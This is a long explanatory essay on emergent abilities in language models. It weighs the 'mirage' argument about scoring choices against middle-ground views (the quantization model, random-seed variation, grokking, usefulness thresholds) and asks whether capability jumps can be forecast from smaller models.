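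The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses a hurdle to illustrate the point. An athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once her usual jump is near that height. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can invalidate all the later ones.

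I think this objection works against the word "mirage" but not against the forecasting claim. For a user, the assistant really does go from useless to useful. But edit distance can be a good predictor even if nobody values it for its own sake, just as a coach can use jump height to predict when an athlete will clear a hurdle. Wei accepts this, writing that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if it could predict exact match, but he says he has seen no substantial evidence of one that does.

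### Too few questions to see a small success rate

The second cause that Schaeffer and colleagues identify is the size of the test. A test of 50 questions can't show any score between 0 and 2%. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly. It will get all 50 wrong about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). If the next model is four times better, with a 0.4% chance, it will still score zero about 82% of the time, so a comparison of the two would probably show no improvement. With 10,000 questions, the models would get about 10 and 40 right, and the improvement would be obvious.

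Large gaps in size between the tested models also make gains look more sudden, as they did in the 2022 survey. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the expense of writing thousands of new questions by asking the model the same question many times. The model samples each answer at random from its own probabilities, and a program checks the answers until it finds one or two correct ones or reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If it finds r correct answers in K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A question that the model first solves on attempt 40,000 gets a rate of 0.0025%, where an ordinary test would almost certainly have recorded a failure.

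The team trained two series of models, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. Small models that would normally have scored zero turned out to have success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates improved steadily with size. They followed the formula:

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

This is p^L in another form, with a positive α and with the length of the answer included in c. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

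log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α log N

Hu and colleagues fitted the line to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made predictions both for each test as a whole and for each question, because performance improves at different rates on hard and easy questions. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

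| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted from the whole test | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing programs), models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on the mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The abstract reports the best of these eight predictions, which is off by 0.05% of the true value. The worst is off by 21%. Even that is impressive for tasks like Emoji Movie, which researchers had often cited as an emergent ability. The method also keeps exact match as the score, so it provides some of the evidence Wei had asked for.

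However, the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every test. Hu and colleagues predicted the part of the curve that ordinary tests can't detect, but didn't follow it through the steep climb that people call emergence. They didn't try the method on models above 10 billion parameters. It also doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing hides a success rate of one in 100,000.

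They also found exceptions among eight BIG-Bench tasks in which models have to pick up deliberately strange patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the straight line. On the other three, some of the smallest models got no correct answers even in 100,000 attempts. A forecaster using the line on tasks like those five would expect the ability to appear later than it does.

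Accumulating errors can't explain this acceleration. If a task has several steps and each follows the formula at its own speed, the slowest-improving step eventually limits performance on the whole task, so the curve falls behind the line instead of getting ahead of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows, though they call their own check of this idea superficial.

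### Tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument in three ways. First, they asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Accuracy showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits, but when they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. When they added more questions, all the models, even the smallest, scored above chance on accuracy. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, while the number of wrong tokens grew roughly in proportion to length.

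This is good evidence that scoring created those particular jumps, because nothing changed except the score and the number of questions. But the agreement with the formula was qualitative, and the three smaller models weren't used to forecast a number for the largest one. Partial credit can also rise for reasons that have little to do with adding. Two four-digit numbers add up to at most 19,998, so a model that has learned that five-digit sums start with 1 gets that digit right without doing arithmetic.

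CSET's point that the finer score came only after the jump also comes up in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a forum thread about the first version of the paper. One participant notes that anyone can find a transformation that straightens a curve they have already seen. A forecaster hasn't seen the curve yet, so they wouldn't know which transformation to use. Another participant replies that partial credit is a natural idea, and predicts that edit distance and the Brier score will continue to show smooth progress on most benchmarks. Researchers could test that prediction fairly by fixing the finer score before they train the next models, so that they can't choose it with hindsight.

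#### The survey of BIG-Bench

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at where others had reported jumps. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable score. Of BIG-Bench's 39 main scores, at most five showed possible jumps, as measured by the benchmark's own ratio of total gain to median step. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of those on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

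The 92% figure is hard to interpret alone, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The comparison within tasks is more convincing. BIG-Bench often applies several scores to the same task, and the jumps mostly don't appear under the others. Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the public answers of Google's LaMDA models and found that the Brier score improved smoothly on tasks where multiple-choice accuracy jumped. But Du and colleagues later showed that a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident.

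Chance may account for some of the reported jumps. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, there are tens of thousands of combinations to search through, and a few will show a sharp rise by luck. (The paper puts the total at around a million, but those three numbers multiply to 88,000.)

Some jumps remain after a change of score. Wei gives the example of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself has a large kink. The mirage argument assumes that the loss on the answer falls smoothly, so this is a serious problem for it. He also shows a task on which several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size. On other tasks, performance gets worse over several sizes before it rises sharply, and he doubts that any change of score would smooth this out. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected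 Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, says that jumps remain under continuous scores and on tasks with only one step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others only seem to, and that their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models. They are blunter in the abstract, where they say that, for a given task and family of models, emergent abilities appear because of the researcher's choice of score rather than fundamental changes in the models.

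#### Making jumps on purpose

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create jumps in image models, which they chose because, as far as they knew, no one had seen abrupt gains in them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and the score jumped. With a cutoff of 0.004, for example, reducing an image's error from 0.0041 to 0.0039 takes it from no credit to full credit.

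They got similar results with handwritten characters. Networks that improved gradually at classifying single characters seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the scoring required them to get every character in a group right. These experiments show that a score can produce a jump without any abrupt change in the model, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way, so the arithmetic and BIG-Bench results matter more.

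### The Korean study and its last step

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, applied the same reasoning to whole steps of a problem instead of tokens. Their test has two sets of 50 questions. The Date questions mention a Korean holiday and an expression such as "the day before yesterday", and the model has to work out a lunar calendar date in five steps. The Zodiac questions take up to seven steps. The model has to work out a person's age from forms of address and Korean customs about age, then find their zodiac animal. A program generated each question with a full solution. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, compared each answer with the solution and identified the first wrong step.

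The weaker models scored almost nothing, and then the scores rose suddenly. LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 3.5 averaged 1%, while Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which was trained on about three times as much text, averaged 8%. OpenAI's o1 did best with 45%. Son and colleagues put the threshold for this rise at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. But by their formula for compute (six times parameters times tokens), the Qwen model used only about 1.5 × 10²⁴, so the stated threshold seems to be roughly ten times too high.

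Son and colleagues tested whether the jump was real by fitting a straight line to the results at each step, leaving out the top five models, and then using the lines to predict those five. The predictions held for every intermediate step and failed only at the last one. They conclude that errors had probably accumulated over the steps. They argue that the last Zodiac step is simple division, which hardly anyone would call an emergent ability, and expect that splitting the tasks further would produce straight lines throughout.

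Their own figures only partly support that explanation. On the Date questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got every step before the last right on 15 of the 50 questions, but finished only 2 of those correctly (13%). DeepSeek-V3 got that far on 20 questions and finished 16 of them correctly (80%). Earlier errors can't explain the difference, because these percentages include only questions with no errors before the last step.

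The numbers are small, and GPT-4o mini falls in between at 31%, so the jump may not be clean. The last Date step also converts a solar date to a lunar one, which involves several operations. Splitting it up might well produce smoother curves, as Son and colleagues expect, but they didn't test this. But if every remaining jump is a reason to look for still smaller steps, no result could count against the mirage view.

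### Would anyone see general AI coming?

The strongest public version of the view appeared within days of the first paper, in a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The article has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and quotes Schaeffer as saying that if general AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". It concludes that we need not worry about stumbling onto general AI by accident.

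That goes well beyond the evidence. The paper covers particular tasks for which researchers already had questions, correct answers and a way to give partial credit. To predict general AI, they would need all three for the abilities that matter, and would need to measure those abilities before models had them. Koyejo makes a claim that is easier to defend in Quanta Magazine, that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects in the same article that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which scores will improve abruptly, or when. In that sense, she says, the abilities are still unpredictable.

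Windows on Theory identifies what I think is the hardest problem. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into simpler parts whose success can be predicted, especially before anyone has solved the task. The parts of four-digit addition are obvious, but for an open problem in mathematics, nobody knows the number of steps or the chance of getting each one right, because nobody has the proof. Even if progress on each part were smooth, the date of the first proof could still be a surprise.

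The distinction between sudden and unpredictable jumps matters for safety. A participant in the forum thread compares a warning that models will suddenly be able to hack into computers at 10²⁸ FLOPs with a warning that this will happen at some level of compute nobody can predict. The ability is equally sudden in both cases, but the first warning gives people time to prepare. The mirage view is useful to forecasters insofar as it lets them give the first kind of warning instead of the second.

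### Turning a finer score into a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues advise anyone predicting how models will scale to consider how the score transforms the loss and whether the test is large enough. They think continuous scores are probably better for forecasting, and that using all-or-nothing scores may require a lot of data.

The forecaster first looks for a score that already changes among today's models, such as the number of correct steps, the probability of the right answer, or the success rate over thousands of attempts. The forecaster then extrapolates that score to the new model's planned size or compute, ideally after checking that the same method would have predicted the latest model from older ones. The result must then be converted back into the score people care about. Fitting that relationship on models that have both scores is safer than trusting p^L, since errors may cluster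 in hard questions or in one difficult step.

The conversion is the weak point for long tasks because it magnifies small errors. If a task has 100 steps and the forecaster expects models to get each step right 98% of the time, the formula gives a 13% chance of completing the task. At 99%, the chance is 37%. Few extrapolations are accurate to within one percentage point, so even if the mirage view is right about a task, a forecast of when models will master it may have to cover a wide range.

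## The middle-ground views: real jumps inside smooth averages

AI progress could be both abrupt and smooth in at least four ways. A model may learn many small skills abruptly while its average performance improves smoothly. Which training runs acquire an ability may depend on luck. A network may make progress internally long before its answers change. Or an ability may improve steadily until it is good enough to use. All four could be true of different abilities, but they call for different forecasts. If models learn skills one at a time, a forecaster needs to know how often each skill is useful in the training text. If usefulness jumps, the forecaster needs to know how reliable a tool must be before people will use it.

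### Many small jumps make a smooth curve

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a sudden new skill can be invisible in the average loss. But a sum of sudden drops could have almost any shape, and the measured loss follows a power law. To explain why, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or a rule such as how to continue a numbered list. In their account, a model either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most useful ones first.

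The power law comes from how often text calls for each skill. Rank the skills from most to least used, and suppose that the share of tokens that depend on the skill with rank k is

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. If α is 1, text calls for the second skill a quarter as often as the first, and for the tenth a hundredth as often. Suppose also that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

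L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that depend on a skill the model lacks. It shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), so the loss above the floor a follows a power law even though the model learns each skill all at once.

The table shows this calculation for α = 1, with a loss of 2 on tokens whose skill is missing and 0 on the rest.

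| Skills learned | Tokens that depend on a missing skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.0121 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.0012 |

Once a model has learned at least ten skills, multiplying that number by ten cuts its loss to about a tenth. Real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available models, which would mean that learning ten times as many skills removes only about 17% of the loss above the floor.

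#### Dating the next skill

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger can hold ten times as many skills, and the loss follows a power law in model size too. For training data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples, τ (the Greek letter tau), to learn a skill. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p(k) examples of skill k, so the model learns the skill when

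D = τ / p(k)

Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten million and takes 1,000 examples to learn. It should appear after about 10 billion tokens of training. If it matters for only one token in a billion, it should appear after about a trillion.

This would give a precise forecast of a sudden event if anyone knew both numbers. A forecaster could estimate τ from skills that earlier models have learned, but the frequency is harder to estimate. It is feasible to count the places in a huge text collection where a model has to continue a numbered list, but it is unclear how anyone would count the places where predicting the next token requires spotting a flaw in a proof. Michaud and colleagues mention that frequencies might be used for forecasting but don't test this. Without the frequencies, a forecaster can extend the average loss and say that more skills will come, which is roughly what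 the strong-emergence view allows.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same argument to derive a joint law for model size and the amount of distinct text, which gives a useful prediction for developers who run short of text. Training repeatedly on the same text doesn't teach new rare skills, so a larger model trained this way should gain less than the law for size alone suggests.

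#### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tried the idea on 500 versions of a small puzzle. The network saw 100 bits (ones and zeros) and had to say whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Extra bits identified the version, which determined the three bits to add. The versions' frequencies followed a power law, so some appeared much more often than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different versions, while the average loss over all 500 followed a power law in data, training time and model size. The researchers had built separate skills into the puzzle, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't show that language also divides into separate skills.

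The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of text. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as expected for a token that depends on a single skill, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, as height depends on many genes. The same idea would explain why some BIG-Bench tasks improve steadily and others jump. The steady ones would draw on skills scattered along the ranking, and the others on one skill or a few neighbouring ones.

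That explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since enough small jumps look the same as smooth improvement. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They did only one training run at each size, so even the sharp drops could be noise.

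They also tried to measure the frequencies directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they worked out how each parameter affected the prediction, then grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory, but a measurement this rough would also be consistent with a fairly wide range of other theories.

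Later work keeps the idea of separate skills but questions how models learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss depends on model size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from first principles, which supports Michaud and colleagues, but its model suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel. If so, forecasters could predict the next skill by measuring the right tokens, whereas a skill learned all at once would show no earlier progress to measure.

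### Chance decides which runs jump

Michaud and colleagues noticed that their puzzle results were less regular across model sizes than across amounts of data, and suspected that a network's random starting point influenced which skills it learned. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this kind of effect by training hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed.

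In the main experiment, the researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this possible at all, they had the models write their answers backwards and gave them hints about the position of each digit. At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that had learned to add longer numbers, another of runs that had largely failed, and few runs in between.

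When scores cluster around two values, a gradual change can look like a jump. Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 80%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size.

| Model | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| D (largest) | 90% | 72% | 80% |

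A developer normally trains each size once. In this example, the first success would come with model A 10% of the time, with B 27%, with C 38% and with D 23%. Whichever model it was, the developer would see a jump from 0% to 80% and might well conclude that the ability appears at that size. Another developer with the same data and settings would probably see the jump at a different size.

Zhao and colleagues found real examples of this. They trained 250 models at each size on a second task, counting from one number to another. They could pick out one seed whose scores jumped suddenly as the models grew and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

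#### Why Zhao and colleagues reject both camps

The researchers dispute the mirage view's claim that jumps disappear under finer scores. They rescored the addition models using the highest loss on any single token in each answer. This score has no cutoff, so it can't create a jump by itself, but the runs still formed two clusters, one of models that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and one of models that hadn't.

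Researchers with a middle-ground view argue, against the strong-emergence view, that models can often first learn an ability at a smaller size than the one at which people notice a jump. On the addition task, none of the smallest models succeeded, but good runs suddenly appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens) in each layer. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes. The task therefore did require a minimum capacity, but someone with one run per size would probably have put it too high.

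The counting task may also answer Wei's objection about tasks on which models get worse before they get better. When Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider, the average score fell and then rose because the proportion of successful runs did. The successful runs themselves kept improving throughout.

#### Larger models and a grammar test

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team started with finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family instead. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

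When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. When the share of exam questions exceeded 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or better. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam answers, and a statistical test rejected a single peak at the 10% mixture. The loss on the training text formed one smooth peak, so chance affected this particular ability far more than it affected the average.

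This is weaker evidence about large models than it may seem. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to reply with a valid option, which is a much simpler ability than answering exam questions correctly. All the copies also shared most of their weights, so the experiment leaves out random variation from full pretraining. Zhao and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded consistently at the 10% mixture, but they gave it five passes over the data and the smaller model only two, so size may not be the only reason.

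The grammar experiment is cleaner because the team trained its models from scratch. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one, but other sentences in the training text favoured one or the other.

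When trained on text that mostly favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they applied still depended on luck, so making a model larger does not always make outcomes more uniform.

#### Forecasting the odds

If chance matters this much, the forecast for the next model should be a distribution. The forecaster estimates the probability that a run will acquire the ability and, separately, how well a successful run will perform. In the illustrative table, someone who knew the success rates of models A to C could expect model D to succeed about nine times in ten and to score about 80% when it did. A single predicted score of 72% would be wrong for every run.

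The forecast also depends on whether the question is about one developer's next model or any developer's. If four developers each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). That chance may be lower if they use similar data and methods, because their results would be less independent.

Companies rarely train a frontier model twice, so nobody can observe the success rate at that scale. A forecaster would have to estimate it from many runs of smaller models, which would work only if the minimum capacity lies within the range of sizes tested. Zhao and colleagues found that success can suddenly become possible at a certain depth. If every small model is shallower than that, even a thousand seeds would give a success rate of zero.

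### Progress inside a network before its answers change

A model's behaviour can also jump abruptly while the network that produces it changes gradually. The standard example is grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described it in small networks learning arithmetic that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The researchers trained a network on half of the division table for the equivalent of a 97-hour clock. They gave it the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn from the examples how they were related.

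The network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it had only memorised them. On the other half of the table, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy there then climbed to nearly perfect at around a million steps.

Scoring the network's answers more finely would not have helped here and might have misled people. The loss on unseen examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so anyone who followed the mirage view's advice and watched that continuous measure would have concluded that the network was getting worse, well before it learned to generalise.

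#### Watching the circuit form

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied such a network to find out what was happening during the plateau. Their network learned to add on a clock with 113 positions after training on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. They worked out its method by examining the trained network's weights.

The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network does this at five frequencies, going round the circle at a different speed for each, and combines the results so that the correct answer stands out. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, performance improved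 slightly. This is strong evidence that they had found the method the network used.

They could then measure how much of this method was already present at earlier stages of training. To calculate restricted loss, they kept only the five important frequencies in the output and checked how well the network performed. To calculate excluded loss, they removed those five frequencies and checked performance on the training examples. The removal should barely affect a network that relies on memorization, but one that relies on the new method should do much worse.

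| Passes over the training data | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | The network memorises its examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still low | The circular method forms, and the network relies on it more and more |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Jumps to nearly perfect | The network sheds its memorised answers |

The circular method was therefore in place before accuracy jumped. The final stage came from weight decay, a common training technique that pushes weights towards zero and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. Once the circular method could produce the right answers, the memorised answers, which needed larger weights, faded and stopped interfering with it.

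Boaz Barak, who wrote the Windows on Theory post about the hurdle, describes a similar result from his work with several co-authors. Their networks learned to tell whether the sum of a few selected bits was odd or even. Error and loss both dropped abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits had already been growing gradually.

#### Would anyone have known where to look?

These experiments show that a precursor can exist even when every score of a model's answers is flat or getting worse, but they don't yet provide a way to forecast. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies that mattered. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen, and that their measures apply to one task in small networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically build such measures from the completed mechanism and then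 apply them to earlier stages. CSET made the same complaint about edit distance.

Understanding a mechanism can still lead to predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. Their account implied that a network that had already grokked could lose the ability if training continued on too few examples, and they then confirmed this in experiments. Forecasters would prefer a prediction about a new ability, but this one did come before the result.

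Large language models may rarely grok in this way. Power and colleagues found that with larger training sets, accuracy on unseen examples rose sooner after accuracy on seen ones. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and data about molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly unusual setup. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 passes over a few thousand examples, which is very different from how developers train on most of their text.

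Induction heads are the best-known case from language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. If a text has mentioned "Professor Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model continue a later "Professor" with "Okafor". Olsson and colleagues, whose research Michaud and colleagues cite, found these heads in language models of many sizes. The heads formed suddenly during training, at about the same time as the models became much better at using earlier context.

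This case complicates the claim that internal progress is gradual, because the change inside the model was abrupt. But the change could give developers another kind of warning. Many abilities that depend on examples in the prompt presumably need some mechanism like this, so a developer who saw it form would know that those abilities had become possible, though not which of them would follow or when.

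### When an ability becomes good enough to use

The remaining claim does not require an abrupt change in the model. In his post on whether emergent abilities are fundamental, a mirage or both, Barak argues that they are not all mirages, because so many real tasks require every step to be right. He concludes that even someone who could precisely predict a model's loss might not know which tasks it could solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

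The completion rate on such tasks already rises late and steeply, and usefulness adds a second threshold, because a person has to decide whether to use the tool. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix a typical bug by hand. Giving the job to an AI agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer loses another 20 minutes untangling its work, then spends the 60 minutes anyway. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time is

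20 + 80 × (1 − p) minutes

If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, using it takes 68 minutes on average, so the programmer is better off without it. At 50%, the work takes the same time with or without the agent. At 60% the average with the agent is 52 minutes, and at 80% it is 36. An improvement from 40% to 60% would therefore give the programmer a reason to start using the agent, but an equal improvement from 20% to 40% would not.

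The change is real for the programmer, and it is also fairly easy to forecast. A forecaster could measure the success rate of successive models, extend the trend, and ask programmers how long they take to check and repair the agent's work. Because the threshold lies outside the model, it can be estimated before any model reaches it. The threshold can also move. If a better testing tool cuts the checking time from 20 minutes to 10, the break-even success rate falls from 50% to 37.5%, and people could suddenly start using a model that hasn't changed.

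#### One programmer's three turning points

*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about using language models, partly fits this description. Willison dates the first inflection point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been available for nine months, but he hadn't used it every day because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly save time. With the new model, the result was generally right by default. He noticed a similar change in OpenAI's coding agent after the company's releases that month.

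Willison's account is very close to the example of the programmer. He describes a tool that went from taking about as much time as it saved to being plainly worth using, which could happen after a moderate gain in reliability. We can't tell from his account how large the gain was. He also writes that many people, including him, spent the December holidays experimenting with the new tools and were ready to use them for real work in January, so some of the change may have come from programmers learning how to use agents.

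Willison's second turning point came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and what he calls Fable-class models. He says these models can solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and suitable tools. In one example, he gave two such models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. It is harder to say whether this turning point was a threshold of usefulness or a new ability. Its date has little to do with the technology, since the US government put Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release and Willison couldn't use it again until 1 July.

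The third, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and games, where one of Willison's predictions failed. In August, Fable 5 built him a game about a raccoon heist that played really poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did much better, but its version became dull after about 90 seconds. In a talk he posted on 27 September, he reassured people that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. He later told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game a lot more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

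The games went from poor to dull to entertaining, which looks like steady improvement that crossed a threshold, although they were different games with different instructions. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the model that changed Willison's mind, on 22 September, five days before the date on his talk. It was already available when he posted his prediction, so trying it would have corrected him faster than any trend line.

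These are one experienced user's judgements, and Willison made most of them in hindsight. He has used Fable 5.2 heavily for several weeks and still can't decide whether it is a fourth turning point or an ordinary improvement. This suggests that calling a model an "inflection point" is partly a judgement people make later, once they know how much their work has changed.

### Can a middle view be wrong?

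On its own, the claim that some jumps are real and others aren't fits any result. If a jump disappears under a finer score, it can be called artificial, and if it doesn't, it can be called real. The more specific middle-ground claims avoid this problem because each rules out some results.

| Claim | What it lets a forecaster state | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn many separate skills abruptly | The average loss, and when a skill will appear if its frequency is known | Frequent checks during a single run show that individual skills improve gradually |
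| Chance decides which runs jump | The odds of success, and the score of a successful run | Many seeds at the size where the jump occurs all get about the same score |
| Progress builds up inside the network first | An early warning, if someone has the right measure | A measure chosen beforehand stays flat until behaviour changes |
| Ability is smooth but usefulness has a threshold | When reliability will reach a known threshold | Reliability on a fixed set of tasks leaps between closely spaced models |

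Existing results already cast some doubt on these claims. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, three models of different sizes all began to improve on the same exams at a loss of about 2.2. If chance had determined when each model acquired the ability, they should have started improving at noticeably different losses. Three runs are too few to settle the matter, but the result is evidence against luck as the main explanation for those exams. The scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, so a single skill learned all at once can't explain the whole rise, though several skills that start to appear at around the same loss could.

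The hidden-progress view is the hardest of the four to refute, because after any failure its defenders can say that the right internal measure exists but nobody has found it yet. It becomes a forecast only when someone names the measure, and the level that would count as a warning, before the behaviour changes.

The claim about usefulness is much easier to test, because it needs no new training runs. Willison's first turning point would be a good place to start. Anthropic's testers said that tasks which were nearly impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come within reach of Opus 4.5 a few weeks later. Someone could give both models the same few hundred coding tasks, several times each. If the older model completes 45% of them and the newer one 60%, a modest gain was enough for the agent to start saving Willison time. If the figures are 5% and 60%, the model's ability jumped as well.

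## Can a jump be predicted from smaller or earlier models?

The three views disagree about which jumps someone could have forecast from smaller or earlier models. Researchers can test this by using only the smaller models' results to forecast the larger models' results, then comparing the forecast with the actual results.

The easiest thing to predict from smaller or earlier models is the score on a known test that small models already pass occasionally. It is harder to predict when a named ability will appear if no current model has it. An ability that nobody has named is the hardest to predict, because forecasters have no test results to extrapolate from.

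### The score on a known test

The best-known forecasts come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code by fitting a power law to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company reports high accuracy but gives no figure for the error. This success doesn't favor any of the three views, because all of them expect the loss to be predictable.

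OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. Hu and colleagues later fitted a law of the same form to success rates from repeated sampling. Suppose k is 0.15 and the average for a small model is 2.8, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 6%. A thousand times more compute would reduce the average to about 1.0, or a typical pass rate of 37%.

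OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. It calls the prediction for the third-easiest group very accurate and the others almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

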